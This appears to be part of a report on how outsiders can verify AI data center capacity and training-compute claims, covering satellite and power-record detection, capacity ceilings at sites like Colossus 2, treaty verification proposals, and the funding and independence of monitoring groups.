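| Power | H100-equivalents | Typical cooling | Where else it is found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 10,000 | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 43% of US commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones |
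| 1 MW | 1,000 | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, mid-size offices |
| 100 kW | 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

Ten thousand H100s fit into a building of about 2,000 square metres, where a row of cooling towers would look very odd. The chillers of a 1 MW data center look like those of a hospital or an office, and a 100 kW data center fits in a 12-metre shipping container.

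The 10 MW line isn't firm. For example, Amazon's data centers without visible fans are probably well above it. The amount of computing a 10 MW site could hold also depends on its chips. It would be about 4,800 H100-equivalents at the ratio Epoch AI found at Horinger, or 11,800 at the ratio it found at Colossus 2. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chips' performance per watt improves about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the largest site that could escape notice would hold about four times as much computing after three years.

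### Four missed sites

The direct evidence for the 10 MW threshold is a single test of software that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. The software classifies whether an image shows a data center. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it recognized every data center above 10 MW in his sample and missed four smaller ones, of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

Those four were the only sites below 10 MW in the sample, and none was larger than 3.2 MW, so the real limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 MW. A classifier that recognized half of all small sites would still miss four in a row about 6% of the time, so the four misses don't show that small sites are undetectable. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10 MW figure comes from one analysis and that more effort, or an intelligence agency, might find smaller sites.

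They don't give the number of large sites in the sample or the rate of false alarms, which may matter more than misses in a search. If an analyst ran the software on a million buildings and it wrongly flagged 1% of them, there would be 10,000 false alarms, whereas Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW. Somebody would have to check each flagged building by eye or against permits.

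### Looking through electricity records

A utility could instead search its records for customers whose load is high and almost flat, day and night. Most shops and offices use much less at night, but many other customers don't:

- At 10 MW, a data center resembles smelters, paper mills, chemical plants, chip factories and large hospital or university campuses. The United States also has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, which average about 75 MW.
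- At 1 MW, it resembles large hospitals, hotels, cold-storage warehouses and telephone exchanges. There are also between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centers worldwide above this size.
- At 100 kW, it is one of millions of mid-size commercial customers in the United States alone.

Even a confirmed data center may have no AI chips. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that over 80% of data centers' electricity went to work other than AI.

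Koopmanschap and Barten suggest combining electricity records with images, because a building that looks ordinary may still use an unusual amount of power. They treat the two checks as independent, so if each wrongly flagged 1% of a million buildings, only about 100 would be wrongly flagged by both. In practice the errors overlap, since a large hospital has chillers on the roof and uses power steadily around the clock. Combining the checks would therefore produce well over 100 false alarms, though still far fewer than the 10,000 from either check alone.

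A power meter that takes frequent readings might distinguish an AI training cluster from a hospital by how its electricity use fluctuates, but somebody would have to install one at every candidate site. Vibration and noise sensors also have to be close to the building, so they can help confirm a suspicion but can't be used to search a whole country. Whistleblowers and sales records can reveal a data center whatever the building looks like, but a small site employs fewer people and leaves fewer documents.

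### Can anyone hide a large site?

When it launched its database, Epoch AI argued that companies can hardly hide the huge chillers that large data centers need. Construction also leaves traces. The sites Epoch AI tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach 1 GW. Throughout that time, crews work on the site and a substation or power plant goes up, and in many places anyone can read the permit files. Cottier thinks it unlikely that many data centers are larger than the ones Epoch AI has found.

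Scher and Thiergart disagree that a search for buildings would be reliable, but they consider a government that has signed a treaty limiting AI training and intends to break it. Epoch AI mostly tracks companies that build fast and often advertise the result. A government trying to hide a training run could spread it over many smaller sites. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each replace one with 100,000. They think a state would accept this even if it cost 30% more. Each site would draw about 6 MW, as much as 5,500 US homes, which is in the range Clymer's sample didn't test.

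This depends on training across distant sites becoming practical. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centers, though over its own fast network. Scher and Thiergart expect such training to work well enough for a determined state, but they say its future success is unclear.

Koopmanschap and Barten take a position between these. They think that hiding 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult, but that nobody could rule out a deliberately concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000. Their figure of a million chips with no known owner sets a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. A cluster of a million H100-equivalents would have about two-thirds of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest known AI data center, and would need about 850 MW of IT power if it used similar chips. A single site that size would be very hard to miss, but the same million chips spread over 100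 sites of 10 MW would be much harder to rule out.

A large secret site is a remote worry when checking a company's claims about its own capacity, but a real one for a treaty, partly because the amount of computing that matters keeps shrinking. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability about threefold each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024, so the data center would shrink from one with conspicuous cooling to one that looks like a hospital. One proposed treaty would monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100s. A cluster of that size draws about 20 kW, roughly as much as 18 homes, which is too little for an outside observer to pick out.

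Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory, while also watching data center construction. Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, and tracking the chips would give inspectors less reason to enter data centers that have none, including secret government ones. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that tracking new chips is easier than finding hidden ones. If tracking worked, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty took effect. That search would have to find the chips already sold, which now amount to tens of millions of H100-equivalents.

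## Testing a training compute claim against a power estimate

Outsiders can test a company's claim that it used 10²⁷ operations to train a model by estimating the power capacity of the training site, then calculating how much arithmetic the chips there could have done. The test is indirect because no camera or electricity meter can measure the number of operations. Colossus 2 is a good place to try this method, since its chips are unusually well documented.

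### From megawatts to operations

In August 2026 Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW of IT power and 2.2 × 10²¹ 8-bit operations a second. The steps between the two numbers are short. Servers account for all but a small part of IT power, and SpaceX's stock market filing describes about 440,000 chips, which works out to about 1.89 kilowatts of server power each. Each chip can do about 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second:

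946 MW ÷ 1.14 = 830 MW of server power

830 MW ÷ 1.89 kW = about 440,000 chips

440,000 × 5 × 10¹⁵ = 2.2 × 10²¹ operations a second

The European Commission's formula then multiplies this peak speed by utilization and by the length of the run. Ninety days is 7.78 million seconds, so at an assumed utilization of 40%:

2.2 × 10²¹ × 0.4 × 7.78 × 10⁶ = 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations

This is 680 times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. It assumes that the whole site worked on one model for all 90 days.

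### How far off the estimate could be

Epoch AI's usual margin of error for power, a factor of 1.4 either way, would put the run between 4.9 and 9.6 × 10²⁷. The power figure for Colossus 2 is probably more accurate than that, but only because it comes from the company's filing, and a test of the company's claims shouldn't rely on the company's numbers. The cooling equipment in the images could support about 850 MW of IT power, which gives 6.1 × 10²⁷, so using the images instead of the filing makes little difference here.

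The type of chip matters more, and images don't show it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) lists xAI's older Memphis site at 340 MW and 5.46 × 10²⁰ operations a second, about two-thirds as much computing per megawatt as Colossus 2. Huawei's site at Horinger has about two-fifths as much. Ranking sites by power can therefore put them in the wrong order for computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, a 1,037 MW site in New Carlisle that Amazon runs for Anthropic has overtaken Colossus 2. But in a report from the same day, Epoch AI called Colossus 2 the world's largest AI data center because it has more computing capacity.

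Utilization is the weakest of these numbers. The Information reported that xAI was getting about 11% of the theoretical speed out of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia chips, according to a person who had seen an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called that appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to get past 40%. A single large run may do better than 11%, because a company-wide average includes chips that sit idle between experiments, but 40% still looks like a generous assumption.

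This is what happens to the 90-day estimate if one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Training compute (10²⁷ operations) |
|---|---|
| 946 MW, 8-bit arithmetic, 40% utilization | 6.8 |
| Power 1.4 times lower or higher | 4.9 or 9.6 |
| Chips like those at Colossus 1 | 4.7 |
| 16-bit arithmetic, at half the speed | 3.4 |
| Chips like those at Horinger | 2.8 |
| 11% utilization | 1.9 |
| 100% utilization | 17 |

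The 100% row is the most useful one for testing a claim. Nobody knows a company's real utilization, but it can't be above 100%.

### Two invented claims

Suppose a company says that it used 5 × 10²⁸ operations to train a model at Colossus 2 in 90 days. Even with every chip running at peak speed the whole time, the site could have done at most 1.7 × 10²⁸. For the claim to be true, the power estimate would have to be too low by a factor of 2.9, which is far more than its likely error, so the claim fails. The three largest AI data centers on Epoch AI's list have about 2.8 GW of IT power together, and if they all had Colossus 2's chips, they would only just reach 5 × 10²⁸ in 90 days at peak speed. At 40% utilization, the run would need about 7 GW.

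Suppose the company claims 10²⁷, about 15% of the 6.8 × 10²⁷ estimate. The claim could be true if, for example, the company used 15% of the chips for 90 days, or all of them for 13 days. The satellite images would look the same in either case. They would also look the same if the company had used 6.8 × 10²⁷ and reported a seventh of it.

An outsider may have reason to doubt a claim that falls between the estimate and the ceiling, but can't rule it out. For example, a claim of 1.2 × 10²⁸ would require 70% utilization for three months, which is hard to believe if competitors struggle to pass 40%.

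To be tested this way, a claim has to state when the run took place as well as where. In January 2026 Colossus 2 had a quarter of the computing capacity it had in June, so it could have done at most 4.3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days. The claim also has to state the type of arithmetic, because chips do 4-bit arithmetic faster than 8-bit.

Musk's statements about Colossus 2 show how quickly a false claim can become plausible. The site lacked the cooling for 550,000 chips in January 2026. *SpaceX plans to build more data center compute* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports that by 25 September Musk was saying it had that many working. That many chips would need about 1.2 GW of IT power. Epoch AI's figure was still 946 MW in November, but the gap is now a factor of 1.25, well within the method's error. The September statement may be true or somewhat exaggerated, and images can't show which.

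### Capacity is only a ceiling

These examples suggest that capacity sets an upper limit on training compute, so images can expose a company that claims too much but not one that claims too little. Air measurements, by contrast, could show that reported CFC-11 emissions were too low, because the CFC-11 in the air had already escaped from somewhere.

If the rule is right, outside checks can catch developers who overstate their compute to investors, but not those who understate it to regulators. At 40% utilization, Colossus 2 would pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a little over three hours, so no estimate of its capacity could contradict a developer's claim that a model trained there stayed below the threshold.

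A ceiling can show that a developer stayed below the threshold, but only at a very small site. To rule out 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, an analyst would need to know that the site had fewer than about 650 H100-equivalents, or roughly 0.6 MW. From above, a data center of that size looks like an office or a hospital.

The rule also overstates what images can detect, because they expose an exaggerated claim only if it exceeds the ceiling. A company that used 10²⁷ operations at Colossus 2 could claim 6 × 10²⁷ without contradicting the images. Musk's gigawatt claim was easy to reject because it was about capacity, which images measure fairly directly. For training compute, the same images leave room to exaggerate by a factor of six or more.

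### Would electricity records close the gap?

Electricity records measure what a site used, so they should be closer to an air measurement. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) argues that anyone who could measure the energy reaching a data center reasonably well should be able to convert it into an approximate number of operations. It notes that economists have similarly used energy consumption to question whether China was exaggerating its GDP growth.

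Records would lower the ceiling. Suppose they show that Colossus 2 ran at full power for 30 of the 90 days and was nearly idle for the rest. The most compute it could have done would fall from 1.7 × 10²⁸ to 5.7 × 10²⁷, which would rule out a claim of 10²⁸ that was consistent with the images.

Power records help much less with understatement. If they show full power for all 90 days and the company reports a run of 10²⁷, then 85% of the estimated computing is unaccounted for. The company can say that it was answering users' questions, running experiments or renting chips to someone else. All of these are normal, and the total load is the same. A fast meter could detect the rhythm of training and show on how many days some training took place, but the company could still say that part of it was for a different model.

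Converting energy into operations also brings back the doubt about utilization, because a chip that is waiting for data still draws power. If a site drew nearly the same power at 11% utilization as at 40%, the same energy use would fit two totals of operations almost four times apart. Air measurements of methane are in tonnes, the same unit as the report they check, but an analyst with an electricity measurement in megawatt-hours still has to multiply it by an assumed factor, much as the compilers of an emissions inventory do. Wasil and colleagues accept that such coarse measurements may detect only large violations.

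The utility's records would miss much of the electricity used at Colossus 2. Tom's Hardware, citing industry analysts, reports that the campus has 89 gas turbines that can deliver about 2.5 GW. The site should eventually get 1.2 GW from the grid, and emissions rules should limit its own turbines to about 1.24 GW. Even then, the utility's meter might cover only about half of the supply, and an outsider would need the gas bills to estimate the rest.

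### Whose run was it?

A power estimate covers a whole data center, which several companies may share, while a training compute claim covers one company's model. Epoch AI lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and the AI coding software company Cursor as users of Colossus 2, but its satellite viewer for the same site lists only Anthropic. Epoch AI acknowledges in its methodology that it is often secret who rents which data center and how much of it.

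Satellite images may not show when a data center's user changes. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of the capacity at Colossus 1, which it said was more than 300 MW and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that Anthropic had started by 1 June, because the announcement promised access within the month. An image from 15 June shows no major change to the site since February, apart from some solar panels. Without the announcement, an analyst would probably have continued to attribute the site's computing to xAI.

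If all the tenants published their training compute, outsiders could at least add up the claims. Suppose Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor each claimed 10²⁸ operations at Colossus 2 over the same 90 days. Each claim is below the ceiling, but the total of 3 × 10²⁸ is more than the site could have done. Methane reports can be checked the same way, except that the error there is a regional total too low to account for the methane in the air. The compute check needs every tenant to publish a figure for the same site and dates, and companies rarely publish any of this.

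Capacity also doesn't show whether the chips were training anything. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic is using Colossus 1 to run finished models. It cites an analysis by Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, which argues that the site is inefficient for training because it mixes three generations of Nvidia chips and the slowest ones slow down the rest. The argument is reasonable, but it comes from a bank, not either company, and xAI said in February 2025 that it was running jobs on more than 150,000 chips there. Colossus 1 would perform 1.7 × 10²⁷ training operations in ninety days at 40% utilization, but none if Anthropic only uses it to serve users.

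Two more complications make even a failed test less conclusive. A developer can split a run across several sites, so the company that claimed 5 × 10²⁸ operations might reply that Colossus 2 did only part of the work. It might also reply that the total includes training an earlier model that it used as a starting point. If a company spent 5 × 10²⁷ operations on a base model last year, then 10²⁷ training it further at Colossus 2, it could defensibly report either 10²⁷ or 6 × 10²⁷ as the model's training compute, but only 10²⁷ should be compared with the site's capacity in those 90 days. A claim is testable only if it gives the sites, the dates and the earlier training that it includes.

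### How verification proposals rank outside observation

Researchers who study how countries could check each other's compliance with an AI treaty mostly rank outside observation below inspections and checks on the chips themselves.

Wasil and colleagues sort ten methods by how much cooperation they need. Satellite images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial records and whistleblowers need little or none. Inspections of data centers, chip factories and AI developers need the other country's permission. Chips that report their location or forbidden uses need an agreement with the countries that make them. They call the methods that need no permission "a valuable starting point" that could plausibly find large AI infrastructure, but say they are limited against determined concealment and violations in software. A training run over the limit at a declared data center is a violation in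 software, and even inspectors on site would probably need chips that log their activity to detect it.

Scher and Thiergart want to track what chips are used for, as well as the chips themselves. A data center would keep a register of its chips' work, and inspectors would verify the entries, partly by re-running some of that work. The operator would then have to show that the unverified chip-hours were too few for a forbidden training run. At Colossus 2, 440,000 chips running for 90 days provide 950 million chip-hours. A run of 10²⁷ operations at 40% utilization takes about 140 million, so inspectors who had verified 90% of the hours could rule it out. To rule out a run of 10²⁵ operations, they would have to verify more than 99.8%.

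They think that recognizing training from power use would probably be difficult when a state is trying to hide it. One alternative they favour is to restrict the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 chips, for example, could exchange data quickly within the group but only slowly with the rest of the site. The slow connection would be enough to send text to users but not to train a large model across groups.

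Baker and colleagues rank verification methods most explicitly. They describe six main layers, any of which could in principle be sufficient alone: security features in the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. They class satellite images and public information as less robust supplements.

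Power measurement is on the list, but with sensors inside the building, near the chips. They would be used to detect declared jobs that run suspiciously slowly, or chips that use more power than the declared work needs. Small margins of error might require one sensor per chip, or millions in total, while one per server rack might be enough if inspectors can tolerate larger errors. Even then, according to the study, such sensors suit rules where it doesn't matter much if a small fraction of the computing goes undeclared.

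This ranking is right for limits on training, but a treaty that limits something else could change it. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), the first few nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied for verification only on what each side could observe remotely, such as by satellite. This worked partly because satellites can help count missiles. A treaty that capped the size of data centers would be somewhat similar, since outsiders can estimate a site's size to within a factor of about 1.4. A cap on training compute would be different, because a site can comply even if it is far larger than it needs to be for training runs within the cap.

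The stronger methods are also mostly unfinished. Scher and Thiergart expect the majority of theirs to need years of research, and Baker and colleagues say that many of the devices they describe don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker and colleagues think the layers that rely on people could start soonest. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, not counting Microsoft's staff. If a developer did 6.8 × 10²⁷ operations of training and reported 10²⁷, the satellite images would be consistent with the report, but some of the people who worked on the model would probably know it was false.

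## Who does the watching and who pays

Outsiders who check reports of emissions or computing need money and instruments, and whoever supplies these can affect what gets measured and published. Governments run the air stations that detected the new CFC-11 emissions. Charitable donors pay for much of the public work on methane and data centers. Commercial firms sell their findings to investors, traders and sometimes the operators they observe.

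### Governments, donors and customers

| Watcher | Main source of money | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| NOAA | US government | Measurements, free |
| AGAGE stations | NASA and agencies in several other countries | Measurements, free |
| Environmental Defense Fund (MethaneSAT) | Donors, with a contribution from New Zealand's government | Maps and data, free |
| Carbon Mapper | Donors | Plume images and rates, free |
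| Climate TRACE | Donors | Estimates, free |
| Environmental Investigation Agency | Donors and grants | Reports, free |
| GHGSat | Customers, including oil and gas companies and governments | Little, most data are sold |
| Kayrros (a French analytics firm) | Customers, including energy companies | Little, most data are sold |
| Epoch AI | Donors and commissioned research | Database and method, free |
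| Federation of American Scientists | Grants | Reports, free |
| SemiAnalysis (a chip industry research firm) | Customers | Some articles, but it sells its data center model |
| SatVu and SynMax | Customers | Sales material, but they sell the data |

The government networks have the best standing with regulators, because their scientists help write the assessments that advise the Montreal Protocol's members. Donor-funded groups usually need an official body to pass on what they find. UNEP's alert system does this for methane, and UNEP plans to add Carbon Mapper's data to it. Bloomberg Philanthropies is paying for the expansion and has also funded Carbon Mapper, so a change in its priorities could weaken both the satellite data and the alerts. Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis have no official body to pass on their estimates, and no agency has to act on them.

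### One satellite, one failure

The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) spent about $88 million to build MethaneSAT and launch it in March 2024. The satellite had surveyed basins in 16 countries when EDF lost contact with it in June 2025. EDF had no other satellite, while GHGSat, with 16, could lose one and keep operating.

No satellite has fully replaced MethaneSAT, which was designed to measure a whole basin's total methane emissions, including those from many small sources. The remaining satellites either miss most small leaks or have pixels several kilometres wide. This matters if small sources release most of the methane, as Williams and colleagues estimate for the United States. EDF's airborne instrument, MethaneAIR, makes the same kind of measurement, but a plane needs permission to enter a country's airspace, which rules it out in many of the countries that don't answer UNEP's alerts.

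### NOAA's money in 2026

NOAA's air measurements depend on a budget that politicians fight over every year. The Trump administration proposed closing the agency's research office, which monitors greenhouse gases around the world. *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research* (Freedman, 2026) reported that in January 2026 Congress was about to reject the proposal. Its bill would give NOAA $6.17 billion, about the same as in 2025, including $634 million for the research office.

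But the White House can hold back money that Congress has approved. In April the University of Colorado institute CIRES, whose staff help run NOAA's flask network, said a federal pause on grants had put its employees at the Global Monitoring Laboratory at risk. That Colorado laboratory detected the CFC-11 slowdown. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026) reports that the institute warned staff of furloughs if the money didn't arrive by 15 May. Its director, Waleed Abdalati, said of the observations, "it's much easier to break than it is to reconstitute". Senator Chris Van Hollen called the holdup a clear violation of the law.

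Meanwhile, the administration had again proposed cutting NOAA's budget, from $6.1 billion to $4.5 billion, and closing its research office. *Michigan researchers, boaters count on NOAA data. Trump wants to cut $1.3B* (La, 2026) gives a somewhat smaller cut. In August NOAA told the people who write its yearly report on the Arctic climate that it would stop supporting the report (*NOAA to end support for Arctic climate change report*, Colman, 2026). The measurements can continue without the report, but fewer people will understand what they show.

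Abdalati is right that rebuilding is difficult. If NOAA stopped sampling for two years and then resumed, analysts could still calculate average CFC-11 emissions over the gap, but they couldn't tell when emissions rose or fell. They would also have to show that the new readings were on the same scale as the old ones. The team could do that in 2018 only because the laboratory had kept checking its scale throughout.

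AGAGE is a partial backup, but NASA pays for part of it, and the administration also wanted to cut NASA's science budget by nearly half. The two stations that traced the gas to China are less exposed to US budget cuts because Korean and Japanese institutions run them.

### When satellite companies withhold images

Methane and data center analysts also rely on ordinary photographs from space, which a government can easily restrict. On 6 March 2026, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, Planet Labs, a US company that photographs all the world's land every day, began delaying new images of the Gulf states by 96 hours. It later extended the delay to 14 days. On 4 April it announced that it would withhold images of Iran and the wider conflict region indefinitely because the US government had asked all providers to do so (Shakil 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely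 withhold Iran war images*). Customers could still ask for particular images. Vantor, formerly Maxar, also limited access but said the government had not contacted it.

The government said it was concerned that Iran could use the images to target US forces. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a space policy non-profit, thought the restriction would do more to stop the American public from understanding the war. In *'It probably will start a precedent'* (Gohd, 2026), she said this seemed to be the first time a company had withheld images of such a large region.

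The US government has limited access to commercial satellite images before. In 2001 it spent at least $1.9 million on exclusive rights to images of Afghanistan from the only commercial satellite with one-metre pixels, according to Kruczek's *When Washington Closes the Shutter* (2026). There are now too many satellites for it to buy exclusive rights from them all, so it asks companies to withhold images. Refusing would be awkward for a US firm because NOAA, the agency that measures CFC-11, also licenses American imaging satellites, and the licences allow restrictions for national security. Planet and Vantor also have large government contracts, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

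According to *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), Planet reopened images of nearly 800 sites in Iran by early July, but the restrictions still covered wide areas of the Gulf in November. The House Intelligence Committee has asked for a plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts.

The EU agreed to a narrower request. Al Arabiya's *EU grants us request to delay satellite images’ release* (2026) describes a 24-hour delay on the free Sentinel images over the Gulf. The Council of the EU's decision (2026) covers only an area within the Gulf of Oman.

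A two-week delay in satellite images is serious for journalists investigating an air strike. It would hardly matter to someone checking a data center that takes a year or more to build, but an indefinite block would matter. Planet's first delay covered Gulf states including the United Arab Emirates, where Khazna is building its Ajman site. The Federation of American Scientists could probably still have caught Khazna's premature claim about the site's steel frame, because it used free Sentinel-2 images and Google Earth pictures from Airbus, a European company. Ajman is on the Persian Gulf, outside the zone covered by the EU's delay. Airbus also supplied the image of the Stargate site in Abilene that Epoch AI published when it launched its database.

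The Planet products that Kruczek lists as withheld are photographs, but a government could also ask Planet to withhold methane measurements, because Planet built and operates Tanager-1, the satellite that Carbon Mapper relies on. European companies have moved to supply the missing images, according to ISS Tracker's *European imaging companies step in to fill warzone gap*. This makes a request from any single government less effective.

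### Selling to the people being watched

GHGSat sells measurements to oil and gas companies, including some whose sites it could expose. It did well in the 2025 blind test, but the client decides what happens to the results. A company that learns of a leak from a private survey can keep it secret, whether or not it repairs the leak.

Customers on the other side of a deal have the opposite interest. SatVu pitches its thermal images to investors who don't want to rely on what data center operators tell them. SynMax, a US firm, sells a similar service built on weekly satellite images of 886 data center campuses, and published a test of its own forecasts in SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?*

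In September 2025 an industry database listed 168 projects, totaling 11 GW, as due to open by the end of June 2026. Of that capacity, 5.5 GW opened on time. SynMax had judged from construction progress that 12 of the projects could not open by their reported dates, and 11 of those were late. It judged the dates of another 39 projects possible but optimistic, and by its own count it was right about 31 of them.

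Half the capacity was late, so predicting "late" every time would have been right about half the time. The second result is therefore a moderate improvement, and the first rests on a dozen projects. SynMax also chose the test, scored it with a business partner's data, and sells access to the forecasts. Still, it had little reason to invent the finding that half the announced capacity was late, and that finding is consistent with what happened at Ajman and Colossus 2.

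Non-profits can have conflicts of interest too. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI wrote to test AI models, and Epoch AI later conceded that it should have been more open about this. Epoch AI also estimates the capacity of OpenAI's data centers. Nothing suggests that the payment affected those estimates, and the published method makes them easier for others to check.

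### Who can repeat the work

Methane research is much more open than data center research. Anyone can download Sentinel-2 and TROPOMI data, so several teams can analyse the same image, as they did in the blind tests. NOAA's and AGAGE's readings are public as well.

For data centers the free images are too coarse for counting fans. The Federation of American Scientists gives prices of roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre for commercial ones. Suppose someone wanted four images a year of 10 square kilometres around each of the 99 sites in Epoch AI's database:

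99 × 4 × 10 = 3,960 square kilometres a year

This would cost about $60,000 at $15 per square kilometre and $1.2 million at $300. A small research group might be able to afford the lower figure, and either is far cheaper than a methane satellite, so money is not the main obstacle to a second open database. SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI have already duplicated some of the work, and they counted almost the same number of chillers at Colossus 2.

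People who track data centers also lack an official figure to compare their estimates with, and often have only a press release or a post on X. Emissions researchers, by contrast, can show that a published inventory is wrong. SynMax points out that the US government has published a monthly list of power plants under construction since 2015, but nothing equivalent for data centers. Grid regulators are beginning to collect such data, but mostly in confidence.

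### How a private finding gains legal weight

An agency can decide in advance whose evidence it will act on. EPA's Super Emitter Program, now facing abolition, did this by certifying outside groups and their instruments, which gave the groups' reports legal force.

Without such a program, outside researchers who find underreporting usually have to persuade an authority to make its own measurements. For Solvay's SF6 emissions, that took years.

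Private groups can also sue polluters themselves. The US Clean Air Act allows this after 60 days' notice, and the NAACP used it to sue xAI. Its case benefits from simple evidence, since a judge can understand a thermal image of hot turbines without much help. Calculated figures are harder to use in court, because US federal judges consider whether an expert's method has been tested, whether other scientists have reviewed and accepted it, and how often it is wrong. The blind releases provide error rates for methane satellites, but nobody has published comparable tests for estimating a data center's capacity from its fans or its load from its heat.

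A false compute claim also has to break a law before a court can act on it. Running a turbine without a permit can be illegal in itself, but exaggerating a chip count online probably isn't unless investors relied on it. Understating training compute to the European Commission could break the AI Act. The act lets a panel of independent scientists alert the Commission if they suspect a model meets the conditions for systemic risk. This may be the closest thing to an official channel for outside estimates of compute, although capacity estimates alone would rarely justify an alert.

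### What operators object to

Operators' most serious complaint is that watchers blame the wrong party or claim too much. The International Energy Agency warns that UNEP may misidentify a leak's operator. The Federation of American Scientists wrote that xAI's 35 turbines in Memphis were in "clear violation" of its permits. The photographs support the count, but whether the extra turbines needed a permit was in dispute. In the same report, the Federation noted that an image from October 2025 showed 12 turbines, fewer than the 15 the county had approved by then. Publishing results that favour the operator gives watchers a good answer to complaints of political bias like xAI's.

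A second complaint is that operators get no chance to reply before publication. UNEP addresses this by waiting 30 days before it publishes an alert. In the US program, an operator that received repeated faulty notices could ask EPA to withdraw the certification of the group that sent them. Watchers of data centers have no common rule of this kind. A waiting period would do little harm to their work, since a building can still be observed a month later.

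Companies also say that outside observation exposes trade secrets. US courts have ruled differently depending on who was looking. In 1986 the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA had not needed a warrant to photograph a Dow Chemical plant in Michigan from a plane after Dow refused an inspection. But in 1970 a federal appeals court sided with DuPont against two photographers whom an unnamed client had hired to photograph a half-built methanol plant in Texas from the air. The plant had no roof yet, so the pictures could have revealed a secret process.

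A data center developer might try DuPont's argument against a competitor that obtains images of its site, because images taken before the roof goes on can show how many rows of racks the developer plans. The argument would be weaker against a research group that has no rival product and buys images anyone could buy.
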